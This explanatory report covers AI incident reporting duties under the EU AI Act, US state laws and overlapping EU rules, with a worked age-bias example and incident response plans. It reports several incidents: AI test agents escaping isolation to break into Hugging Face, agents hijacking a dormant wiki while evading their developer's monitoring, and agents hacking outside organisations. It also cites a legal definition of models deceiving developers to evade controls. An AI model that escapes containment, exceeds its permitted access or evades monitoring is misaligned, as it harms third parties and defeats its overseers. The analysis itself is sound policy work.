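Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In the final text of the Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026), the amended Article 113 does not postpone Article 73 or the monitoring duty in Article 72. It does postpone the deployer's duty in Article 26, so that duty has not started.

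In practice, Article 73 binds almost nobody until the postponed rules on classifying systems as high-risk take effect. The exemption for products already on sale also covers incident reports, because its wording in the amended Article 111 applies to the whole Regulation except the bans in Article 5.

Latvijas Banka reaches the same result more directly, by giving the reporting duty the same two start dates as the other high-risk duties. This is one supervisor's reading, not a ruling, but it fits the text well. The CV provider should use the time before the duty starts to prepare.

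### Suppliers of models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to suppliers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable models on the market. These suppliers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The National Law Review notes that the Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

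The Act sets no number of days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The Code is voluntary, and suppliers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its limits for a first report depend on the harm:

| Harm linked to the model | Limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
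| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The five-day category has no counterpart in the Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition covers AI systems rather than models, and it includes a security breach only if the breach leads to one of the four harms. A signatory may therefore have promised to report a breach that the Act alone would not clearly require it to report.

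In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, with guidance on what to include. It is separate from the September 2025 template for high-risk systems. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Omnibus also sends some reports on high-risk systems to the AI Office rather than to a national authority. This applies when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, or when the system is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. There are exceptions, including for critical infrastructure and regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as part of a wider shift towards central enforcement. The CV provider builds on another company's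 model, so it would still report to national authorities. If its supplier launched a rival CV-screening product, the supplier would report incidents involving that product to the AI Office.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. OpenAI also told the AI Office, as Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. This does not show that OpenAI was legally required to do so, because a company can tell a regulator more than the law requires.

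Anselm Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while Article 55 applies to suppliers of models already on the market. The evaluation was internal, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was a research model it had never released. The company might also be helped by Article 2(6), which, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

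Herbosch argues instead that this incident was reportable, although future ones may not be. The facts and the wording of the Act offer arguments for that conclusion. The incident involved two models, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes only one of them as unreleased. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the EU market, OpenAI was already its supplier under Article 55, and the exemption for pre-market testing would not clearly cover it. Article 55 also requires suppliers to manage systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which suggests that its duties are not limited to what happens after release.

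A weaker argument is that the last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The agents reached a real company, but in the Act, this phrase refers to tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep the agents isolated.

Even if Article 55 applied, OpenAI could argue that the break-in was not serious enough. It caused no physical injury and only limited financial damage, so it does not easily fit any of the Act's four kinds of harm. It fits much better into the category of serious cybersecurity breach in the Code, which OpenAI has signed. The case for a duty to report therefore seems fairly strong if a released model played a real part in the attack, and weak if the unreleased model carried out all of it.

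The AI Office has asked for more information without publicly settling the question. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after agents from both companies hacked outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The AI Office's formal requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a further round of questions in November about how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

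Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that happen in pre-release testing. He contrasts this gap with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. This is a good argument for changing the rules, because companies run their most demanding tests before a model goes on sale, but it does not show that the present rules already cover those tests.

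### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki in spring 2026 and exchanged messages on it for about two months, producing around 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the activity, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. The company confirmed the incident on 5 September and later sent the Commission an incident report, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

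The argument against a duty to report is stronger here than for Hugging Face. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. An unwanted takeover of an abandoned site does not obviously disrupt infrastructure, breach fundamental rights on a large scale or seriously damage property. The exemption for testing might apply too, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents ran on released models.

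However, using someone else's website without permission for two months could count as a cybersecurity breach under the Code, especially if the agents bypassed access controls. It is harder to say whether the breach was *serious*. OpenAI called the incident a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents behaved in ways nobody had intended. A regulator may want to know about misalignment, but it is not one of the Act's four kinds of harm, and the Code sets no reporting deadline for misalignment that causes none of those harms.

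The Commission has not said when the report arrived or which duty OpenAI filed it under. Reuters established that the company's leadership knew weeks before the public did. If the five-day limit applied and the report came only after the public confirmation, it was very probably late. If OpenAI told the AI Office privately when its leadership found out, the report may have been on time.

OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a report is due. A supplier can't be sure from the law's text alone whether it must report a doubtful case, so it should record its reasons for reporting or not reporting each one.

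### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents". The CV provider would not have to report under any of them because it does not develop such a model. Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define the term identically. It covers four events:

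- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count.

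California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York gives them 72 hours. The Illinois deadline may differ even if the definition of an incident is the same, so a developer should check SB 315 itself.

The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so only the fourth event could apply. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it meets every condition. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it is unclear whether they tried to hide this or used every available means to finish the task. The test was meant to measure their hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably does not apply. The hardest condition to meet is increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was small and far removed from mass injury.

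Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't know whether a model deceived it, or what the incident implies about future risk, until someone has investigated. A law that requires a report only when the answers are clear will miss many of the cases it was meant to uncover. The reports need little more than a date and a short summary, so a lower threshold would add very little work for developers. The EU Code's five-day category avoids part of this problem, since developers must report a serious security breach even without proof of deception or catastrophic risk.

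### Overlap with GDPR, NIS2 and DORA

One fault can start several clocks under EU law, each with its own trigger and its own authority.

| Law | What triggers a report | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the organisation responsible for the data becomes aware |
| NIS2 (cybersecurity) | A significant incident at an essential or important organisation, such as a power company | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month later |
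| DORA (financial sector) | A major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware |

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026.

Article 73 reduces duplicate reporting. If a provider of a system for a listed use already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, it has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The European Commission gives the example of a power company whose AI system decides which areas lose electricity during a shortage. If the system systematically cuts off poorer areas, the company has to report the discrimination under the AI Act, even though it reports supply disruptions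 under other rules. This exception would not exempt the CV fault, because that fault is a breach of fundamental rights.

### The reporting clock for the CV example

Suppose the faulty update goes out on Monday 7 February 2028 and changes the product's design enough to bring it under the Act. The support engineer reads the complaint on Thursday, and on Friday colleagues compare the rankings from before and after the update.

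| Time | What happens | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Thu 10 Feb, 10:00 | The engineer reads the complaint | The provider logs the time and, to be safe, counts the outer limits from here |
| Fri 11 Feb, 15:00 | The comparison shows that applicants over 50 dropped after the update | A causal link is now reasonably likely, so the provider must report immediately |
| Fri 11 Feb, 16:00 | The provider tells the employer, which suspends the ranking | Under the draft guidance, the employer should tell the authority by 16:00 on Saturday |
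| Fri 11 Feb, 18:00 | The provider sends a short first report, then rolls back | The authority has until 18 February to take appropriate measures |
| Sat 12 Feb | | Outer limit if the fault is a widespread infringement |
| Fri 25 Feb | | Outer limit if it is not |

The provider should also tell its model supplier on Friday. If the supplier's model has systemic risk and contributed to the fault, the supplier may have to file its own report with the AI Office. Under the Code, the supplier's 15 days to report start when it learns that its model was involved, and it may never learn this unless the provider tells it.

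In a second version, Friday's investigation also reveals that the update let recruiters at another company open this employer's applicants' CVs. The employer decides why and how to use the applicants' data, so under the GDPR it is the employer that must report the leak. The provider handles the data on the employer's behalf and must tell it without undue delay, which it does at 16:00. These deadlines then apply in addition to those above:

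| Deadline | Who reports | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 12 Feb, 15:00 | Provider, early warning under NIS2 | If NIS2 covers the provider and the incident is significant |
| Sat 12 Feb, 16:00, or earlier | Employer, first notice under DORA | If the employer is a financial firm and the incident is major |
| Mon 14 Feb, 15:00 | Provider, notification under NIS2 | As for the early warning |
| Mon 14 Feb, 16:00 | Employer, to the data protection authority | Unless the leak is unlikely to put applicants at risk |

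If the leak is likely to put applicants at high risk, the employer must also tell them without undue delay. CVs contain home addresses, phone numbers and sometimes details of illness, so the employer would also need to consider on Friday whether the risk is that high. It would have to report the leak separately from the rankings, because the two reports go to different authorities and concern different harms, though some older applicants might have suffered both.

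The 72-hour deadline would apply to the leak even if it happened in December 2026. The provider and the employer would have no fixed deadline under the AI Act for reporting the age discrimination, although the applicants could already bring claims under equality law.

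## What a response plan contains

A response plan covers everything from the first sign of trouble to a safe restart. Most plans for AI products borrow their structure from cybersecurity, where the usual starting point is SP 800-61, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its current third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) ask every organisation to have a policy that defines an incident, explains how to judge its severity and states who may disconnect or shut down systems. The guide covers only cybersecurity, and it leaves out step-by-step instructions because the details change too often for a single document.

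### Three documents that adapt the NIST guide to AI

Three published documents address some of these gaps: the Coalition for Secure AI's framework, the AI Safety Institute's approach book and the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*. The San José plan is a template that other public agencies can fill in.

| Document | What it adds to the NIST guide | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI, framework | What to log and save from an AI system, and how to contain different designs | Worked examples of faults without an attacker |
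| AI Safety Institute, approach book | A way to classify systems by how well a company can observe and control them | Triggers, severity levels and procedures |
| City of San José, template | AI-specific reasons to activate the plan, and three response levels | Numerical triggers, rollback, and saving prompts and model versions |

The coalition wrote its framework mainly for security attacks. It lists algorithmic bias and drift as types of incident and tells companies to keep a playbook (instructions for one type of incident) for each, but its six sample playbooks and five case studies all concern attacks. Its triage steps require responders to confirm that they have a security incident and then classify it by type of attack. A team that followed these steps literally might close the CV case at once, because nobody had attacked the system.

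All three documents broadly follow the four stages of NIST's previous revision, from 2012: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The AI Safety Institute credits this cycle to revision 3, where Nelson and colleagues present it as the old model. The mistake does little harm, since Nelson and colleagues let organisations use whichever cycle suits them. Their main practical change is that responders should share lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for recovery to finish. If the CV provider learns on Friday that nobody tests updates for their effect on older applicants, it should add that test the same day, because another team may be about to ship an update.

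### Inventory, triggers and complaints

The plan starts with an inventory, because responders can't roll back a product without knowing what it's made of. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends listing every model in use with its owner, data, risks and importance to the business. It also recommends listing prompts and outside components. The CV product's entry should also show which employers have which version, where the off switch is, who to call at the model supplier at night, and when the supplier plans to retire the model.

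A trigger is a condition that makes someone investigate or act. Chen and colleagues reproduce one from Microsoft, a monitor that raises a high-severity alert if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within 60 minutes. A lower limit or a shorter period would catch more faults but cause more false alarms. Like other checks for outages, this trigger would miss the CV fault. Logging the twelve things on the coalition's list might not expose it either. The list includes the prompt, the output, the model version and a measure of drift, but nothing about how different groups fare. If older applicants' scores fall while younger applicants' scores rise, the overall distribution may hardly change.

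To catch this fault, somebody has to count results by age. Of the employer's 1,000 daily applicants, 200 are over 50. If they are as well qualified as the rest and the ranking treats them equally, about 20 of the top 100 will be over 50. The daily count has a standard deviation of about 3.8, and chance alone would produce 12 or fewer on about one day in 50 and nine or fewer on less than one day in 500.

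Adding up several days makes a small bias easier to find. Suppose an update lowers the average number of older applicants in the daily top 100 from 20 to 16. A daily limit of 12 has roughly even odds of catching this within a week, but it also causes a false alarm in about one week in ten when the product is fair. A limit of 80 over five days has similar odds of catching the bias and causes a false alarm in only about one week in 100. Each employer should set limits from its own records, because the share of older applicants differs from job to job.

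Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. Under San José's template, residents, contractors and outside organisations can report by e-mail, and the response team should err on the side of finding harm when there is a plausible argument for it. The provider should collect complaints from all its customers in one place. Nelson and colleagues point out that a service provider can sometimes detect an attack before its customers do, because it can compare events across them. Similarly, with the CV fault, three employers who each receive one complaint about age may see nothing unusual, but the provider sees all three arrive in the week of an update.

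### Severity levels

The severity level determines who gets involved and how fast they must act. The City of San José uses three levels. Low-risk incidents are minor errors, such as an occasional wrong recommendation from a normally accurate system, and the response team handles them with the system's owner. Medium-risk incidents include frequent errors and systems that sometimes don't let a person override them. High-risk incidents include privacy violations, algorithmic bias and clear evidence of harm in areas such as healthcare or employment. Executives, public relations staff and elected officials join the response to these. The template also lists factors that move an incident up a level, such as an effect on people's livelihoods.

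A city can use this scale to sort incidents across many systems. It is less useful to the CV provider, because almost everything that goes wrong with a hiring product affects employment and would count as high risk. The provider needs levels that distinguish one hiring incident from another. It could base them on whether the fault forms a pattern and whether any rejections have gone out.

The template's definition of a near miss also needs changing. It counts an event as "near harm" only if whatever prevented the harm was not there for that purpose. Suppose the employer's evening check catches the faulty rankings and somebody stops the midnight e-mails. No applicant receives an unfair rejection, and the check existed to prevent this, so the event arguably counts as neither harm nor near harm. The provider should still treat it as an incident, because the ranking is faulty and other employers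 may not have run the check.

### What evidence to save first

Responders should save evidence before they change the product, because a rollback or a new prompt can erase the state that caused the fault. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making copies before containment, including of the model's weights and any database the model searches. It also advises keeping the raw outputs, because responders may not be able to reproduce them.

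The CV provider can't copy its supplier's weights, but it can ask the supplier in writing to keep the model available. Besides the exact model identifier, both prompts and the settings, it should save:

- each CV as the product sent it to the model, with the score and rank that came back
- the release log, showing which employer received the update and when
- the list of applicants who received rejection e-mails

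San José's template adds a custody log that records who handled each item, when, and where it was stored. The log includes identifying details such as a computer's serial number and network address, which would do little to explain a bad ranking. The provider would need to replace them with model and prompt versions.

The employer should hold the rejection e-mails before making the copies, because copying could delay containment. Only the investigators should have access to the saved CVs, which are personal data.

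### How well each company can see and control the product

The right response also depends on which of the AI Safety Institute's four classes a company falls into. The classes are based on observability, which is how far people can monitor a system's internal state, data flows and reasons for its decisions in real time, and controllability, which is how far they can limit the effects of its behaviour. The institute mainly recommends moving step by step towards the ideal class, so the priorities in the last column are one way of applying its scheme to the CV product.

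| Class | Example | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal: can see and control | The provider has rankings by age and can roll back | Isolate the smallest faulty part and keep the rest running |
| Limited observation: can control but not see | The employer can switch the ranking off but sees only the number of CVs processed | Hold the e-mails, then get the logs before stopping anything more |
| Limited control: can see but not control | A recruiter notices the pattern but can only write to the provider | Call someone who has the power to stop the ranking, and agree in advance who that is |
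| Unmanaged: can neither see nor control | The employer has no figures by age and no off switch | Stop sending applications to the product until it has at least one of these |

Companies can be in different classes for the same product. The model supplier controls the model but never sees the rankings. The employer can't change the model, though it sees who reaches the shortlist. A plan therefore needs a class for each company. The contract can fill some of the gaps in information and control by giving the employer age figures and an off switch.

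Companies in the ideal class can act on the smallest faulty part. In the institute's warehouse scenario, a well-prepared company blocks one unauthorised shipment while its AI agent carries on with other work. The institute would eventually like an AI "incident judge" to find causes and choose containment by itself, but it gives no test results for this proposed design. Automation seems reasonable for steps that are easy to reverse, such as holding e-mails. Letting one AI system correct another's hiring decisions without a person checking the result would be much riskier.

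### Containment options

There are usually several ways to contain a fault. The table orders them by how much service users normally lose, starting with the least.

| Option | What users lose | In the CV product |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter filters | Some inputs or outputs | Remove birth dates and graduation years from CVs before ranking |
| Human approval | Speed | A recruiter must approve every rejection |
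| Feature off | One function | Recruiters get an unranked list |
| Rollback | Everything new in the update | The old model and prompt return for every employer |
| Full stop | The whole product | Employers must collect applications another way |

The least disruptive option is not always enough. Filters could easily fail in the CV product, because a CV that lists 30 years of work reveals the applicant's age even without a birth date. Human approval protects applicants only if recruiters have the time to read the result and the power to change it. Which option is least disruptive also varies between products. Ranking is the CV product's main function, so switching it off would disrupt recruiters' work more than a rollback, which gives them a ranking that worked last week.

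The response also depends on the product's design. For an AI agent, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests disabling its tools, and for a system that remembers past conversations, resetting the memory. If a system searches a set of documents, responders can quarantine the bad source. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) lists further options for responding to misuse, such as blocking particular users or limiting how often they can query a model. Blocking users would not help the job applicants, because no user is misusing the product. The article also warns that few of these options work once a developer has released a model's weights, because other people can run their own copies.

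In practice, engineers often improvise. Chen and colleagues found that Microsoft's engineers resolved 22.4% of severe generative AI incidents with ad hoc steps, 15.2% with a rollback and 7.6% by adding or disabling features. Another 19.7% ended without intervention. These figures don't show which responses worked best, and they include many outages where unfair decisions were not a concern.

Temporary measures tend to stay in place after people forget why they exist. San José's template suggests considering how long each one should last, for example four hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one. If recruiters start approving 900 rejections a day as a temporary measure, the plan should set an end date, because they will probably start reading less carefully well before the repair is ready.

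### When rollback fails

Rollback works best when an update caused the fault and the old version still exists. If the supplier has retired the old model, the CV provider could restore last week's prompt but would have to run it on the newer model. Nobody has tested that combination, and the fault will remain if the newer model caused it. The provider can prepare by agreeing an overlap period with the supplier and testing a second model as a fallback. If neither the old model nor the fallback is available, the safest choice is to switch the ranking off.

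A rollback also leaves faulty stored data in place. Suppose the product saves each applicant's score and reuses it when that person applies for another job. After the rollback, new applicants get fair scores, but everyone who applied during the faulty week keeps a bad one. The provider has to find, delete and recalculate those scores. The same problem arises if the product learns from past shortlists, because its training data will include a week with almost no older candidates.

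Rolling back can also cause problems. The previous version may contain a security hole that the update closed, or may not work with a database that the update changed. If the rankings had been drifting for months before anyone noticed, last week's version may be nearly as unfair as this week's. The provider should run the age count on the old version before relying on it.

Even a successful rollback does not undo what the product has already done. The rejection e-mails are in people's inboxes, and recruiters have started inviting other candidates.

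### Repair, tests before restart and review

The CV provider changed the model and the prompt at the same time, so it must find out which one caused the fault. It can take one day's 1,000 applications and rank them with all four combinations of old and new model and old and new prompt, several times each because the output varies. If older applicants rank lower whenever the new model is used, the model is the cause. If they rank lower only when the new model and the new prompt are used together, the combination is the cause. If the supplier has already retired the old model, the provider can test only the new model with each prompt, which can show whether the prompt matters but not whether the old model would have been fair.

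The Coalition for Secure AI recommends testing for robustness and bias before a full return to service, then restoring the product in phases with closer monitoring than usual. San José's template adds that responders should verify that the system still meets its original purpose, which is useful because a hurried repair can fix one fault by creating another. For example, prompting the model to favour long careers might put older applicants back in the top 100 at the expense of equally good younger ones.

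The coalition also recommends a review within one to two weeks after an incident ends, without looking for someone to blame. The review should produce a timeline and a list of actions, each with an owner and a deadline. San José's questions include whether everyone heard about the incident in time and whether somebody failed to follow a procedure. In the CV case, the review would need to explain why the update went out without an age test and why a complaint on Thursday did not lead to containment until Friday.

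### Do response plans shorten incidents?

These three documents give expert recommendations, and none reports a test of whether companies that follow its advice recover faster. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts and leaders to rank ways of improving AI security. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. These rankings are also opinion, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

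The nearest evidence comes from troubleshooting guides, which give engineers steps for diagnosing and fixing a specific technical problem. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Microsoft brought severe cloud incidents under control about 2.3 times faster when there was a guide for the incident. Chen and colleagues also found shorter times for generative AI incidents with a guide. Both comparisons are observational. Teams tend to write guides for problems they have seen before, which are probably easier to fix, so the guides may account for only part of the difference.

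*Diviner* (2026) describes an AI assistant for engineers who run large-scateale infrastructure. When engineers used the assistant with workflows written by experts, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter than in incidents without it. The paper cautions that the two groups may also have differed in their incidents, staffing and teams. The experiment in *Nissist* (2024) had a better design but was very small. Twenty engineers worked on five incidents, and half of the attempts at each incident used an assistant built on troubleshooting guides. The assistant handled 77% of the simple cases and 53% of the hard ones without human intervention. The experiment tested software that uses guides and did not compare teams with and without a plan.

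In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the responses to AI incidents described in thousands of media reports, including restrictions, shutdowns and investigations. They warn that their data does not show whether a response reduced harm, or even whether the company carried it out.

A basic plan is still worth writing, because it takes little effort compared with the harm of a week of unfair rejections. *SoK* (2026), a review of what influences cybersecurity incident response, reports that playbooks can help make up for a lack of experience. But the quality of the document matters. In an internal Microsoft study described by Unnikrishnan and colleagues, the most common problems with troubleshooting guides were missing information (32%), broken links (13%) and incorrect instructions (11%). *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a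 Large Language Model* (2026) criticizes security playbooks for often exceeding 40 pages and prescribing actions too vague to carry out directly. The paper promotes a rival method, but its criticism is a good reason to put the urgent steps on one page and everything else in an appendix.

### A one-page plan for the CV product

This plan belongs to the provider, and the employer has agreed in the contract to carry out its own steps. The limits and times are invented to suit the employer in the example. The age count runs at 18:00, six hours before the rejection e-mails go out. It uses birth dates from the application form, which are never given to the ranking system. Each test pair consists of two CVs that are identical except for signs of age.

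**Triggers**

| Signal | Action |
|---|---|
| 12 or fewer people over 50 in a day's top 100, or 80 or fewer over five days | Hold that night's e-mails and investigate within four hours |
| Nine or fewer in one day, or 12 or fewer on two days in a row | Declare an incident |
| Three complaints about age in five working days, from all employers together | Investigate within four hours |
| After a change of model or prompt, the younger CV ranks higher in more than 115 of 200 test pairs | Stop the release, or declare an incident if it is already live |

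**Severity**

| Level | Criteria | Contain within | Who directs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Unfair pattern, and rejections have gone out | One hour | Incident commander, who also informs the chief executive |
| Major | Unfair pattern, but no rejections have gone out | Before the next e-mails | Incident commander |
| Minor | One odd ranking and no sign of a pattern | Next working day | Duty engineer |

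**First 24 hours of a critical incident**

| Time after the alarm | Action |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | The duty engineer logs the time and calls the incident commander. The employer holds all rejection e-mails. |
| 1 hour | The employer switches the ranking off. The engineer saves the model identifier, prompts, settings and logs. |
| 2 hours | The commander alerts every employer with the same version and the model supplier. Legal checks the reporting deadlines and sends any report due before a change to the product. |
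| 4 hours | The engineer rolls back, ranks the day's applications again and repeats the age count. If the count is still low, the ranking stays off. |
| 12 hours | The provider lists every applicant whom the faulty version ranked. The employer stops any automatic deletion of their data. |
| 24 hours | Engineers finish testing the four combinations of model and prompt. The commander sends employers a written update and a date for re-ranking. |

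**Restart the updated version only if:**

- engineers can reproduce the fault and make it disappear by reversing a specific change
- the younger CV ranks higher in 85 to 115 of the 200 test pairs
- ranking the last five days' 5,000 applications again puts at least 90 people over 50 in the 500 top places
- a trial on one job in ten runs for five working days without setting off a trigger
- the incident commander and the employer's overseer both approve in writing.

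A fair product would pass the pair test about 97% of the time. It would fail the 90-person test by chance roughly one time in nine, which is acceptable because the old version can stay in service while engineers check again.

### Finding and re-ranking the applicants already harmed

With this plan, the age count would probably have caught the fault on Monday evening, before any e-mails went out. In the invented week, nobody looked at the rankings by age until Friday afternoon. By then the employer had sent e-mails on four nights, and 3,600 people had received a rejection. The faulty version had ranked 800 applicants over 50. About 80 of them would normally have reached a top 100, so if almost none did, up to 80 people lost the chance to have a recruiter read their CV. The provider should report both the 800 and the 80, because all 800 went through an unfair ranking even if most would have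 received a rejection anyway.

The provider should find these people through the model and prompt versions in the logs, not by date alone, because an update may reach some employers hours later than others. It should then re-rank all 4,000 applications with the last good version, comparing each with the others from the same day. Re-ranking only the older applicants would miss anyone else whom the update disadvantaged, such as people returning from a career break. Since scores vary from run to run, the provider could rank each day's applications three times and forward everyone who reaches the top 120 at least once.

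A recruiter should then read the CVs of those who missed the original top 100, without seeing either score. If no good version is available, recruiters can read all 800 older applicants' CVs, which takes six hours and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. The employer should add the strongest candidates to the interview list without removing anyone it has already invited.

Applicants who get a second chance need notice that their application is open again, and enough time to reply. Some will have accepted other jobs. If the employer has already filled the position, it can offer an interview for a similar one, but it should get legal advice before contacting the applicant, because someone who lost a fair chance at the original job may have a claim.

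## How responsibilities are assigned

The one-page plan for the CV product assigns tasks to an incident commander, a duty engineer and an overseer. It doesn't specify who is accountable for each task, or who takes over when that person is asleep or on holiday. A RACI matrix and a list of deputies can record both.

The sample matrix from the Coalition for Secure AI covers five activities: declaring an incident, investigating the technical problem, taking the model offline, handling external communications and writing the report afterwards. The incident commander is accountable for declaring the incident, for the report and for taking the model offline, which an AI engineer carries out.

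Each activity has exactly one accountable role, so the matrix follows the main rule of the method. However, the commander has to consult legal staff before taking the model offline, which could cause delay. In the invented week, the CV provider lost time on Thursday partly because the head of product wanted a legal opinion. Legal advice may be worth waiting for when a step is hard to reverse, but a company can switch a ranking back on in minutes.

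The matrix has no column for the deployer, the model supplier or the overseer, and no row for reporting to an authority. Elsewhere in its framework, the coalition divides security duties between "providers" and "consumers" of AI. Providers, including model developers, are responsible for the model's robustness and the infrastructure it runs on. Consumers manage prompts, filters and compliance, and detect incidents. This division gives the CV provider and its model supplier different duties, but the coalition counts both application developers and the organisations that use their products as consumers. The CV provider and the employer would therefore both be responsible for detecting the faulty rankings, and each could leave it to the other.

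The framework also contains a matrix for security staff who maintain playbooks, but it does not follow the rules. Two of its eight tasks, connecting the playbooks to the software that runs them and applying digital signatures, have no accountable role. For version control, security architects are accountable, but nobody is responsible for doing the work. A company should check its own matrix row by row, since even experts can leave these gaps.

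### A matrix based on nine interviews

*AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations* (Engel and Duske, 2025), presented at the information systems conference AMCIS 2025, develops a RACI matrix for AI governance as a whole. The matrix covers activities for the whole organisation and for individual AI systems. Engel and Duske drew on a literature review and interviews with nine AI governance leaders from multinational organisations. They used design science research, in which researchers build something to solve a practical problem and then evaluate it.

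They concluded that large organisations need central accountability among chief executives and their peers, as well as specialised AI roles that carry out the work throughout the company. For the CV provider, this would mean one executive answering for AI governance overall, while engineers and product staff handle each update.

The evidence is thin because nine people's opinions on whether a matrix looks workable can't show whether companies that use one contain incidents faster. All nine also lead governance programmes at multinationals, so they may like formal structures more than the engineers who have to follow them do. A provider with 30 employees won't have most of the specialised roles.

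### A matrix for the CV product

The three companies first need a way to divide the work. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) analyses how duties fall on model makers, companies that fine-tune a model, companies that build it into products, and deployers. It builds on the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Control and capability are enough to assign most of the rows for the CV product. The employer decides when rejection e-mails go out, so someone there should be accountable for holding them. Only the provider can restore last week's version for every customer, so it is responsible for the rollback.

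This division could change if the provider trained the supplier's model further on its own data. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, legal duties may shift depending on how much the model is modified and who controls the resulting system.

The matrix below covers eight activities and seven roles. Four of the roles are at the provider, two at the employer and one at the model supplier. Reporting and restarting have two rows each because the provider and the employer make separate decisions.

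| Activity | Provider: head of product | Provider: incident commander | Provider: duty engineer | Provider: legal | Employer: overseer | Employer: head of recruitment | Supplier: incident contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a new model or prompt | A | I | R | C | I | I | C |
| Check the rankings by age each evening | – | I | I | – | A, R | I | – |
| Declare an incident | I | A | R | I | I | I | I |
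| Hold the e-mails and switch the ranking off | – | I | I | – | A, R | I | – |
| Roll back for every employer | I | A | R | C | I | I | C |
| Send the provider's report to the authority | I | C | C | A, R | I | I | I |
| Send the employer's report to the authority | – | I | – | C | C | A, R | – |
| Re-rank rejected applicants and reopen applications | I | I | R | C | C | A | – |
| Release the repaired version | C | A | R | C | C | I | I |
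| Start using the ranking again | – | C | I | – | A, R | I | – |

Holding the e-mails requires no consultation. A rollback requires consulting the lawyers, because it changes the system and the provider may have to tell the authority first. "Informed" usually means that people hear about a decision afterwards, but the employer must hear about a new model or prompt before its release, so that the overseer can watch the first evening's rankings more closely.

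An earlier draft of this invented matrix had three faulty rows.

| Row in the draft | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the authority | Two accountable people, one at each company | A row for each company, because each has its own legal duty |
| Restart the ranking | Two accountable people, because the commander and the overseer both had to approve | One row for releasing the repaired version and another for using it |
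| Re-rank rejected applicants | No accountable person, although an engineer ran the ranking and recruiters read the CVs | The head of recruitment is accountable, because the employer decides whom to interview |

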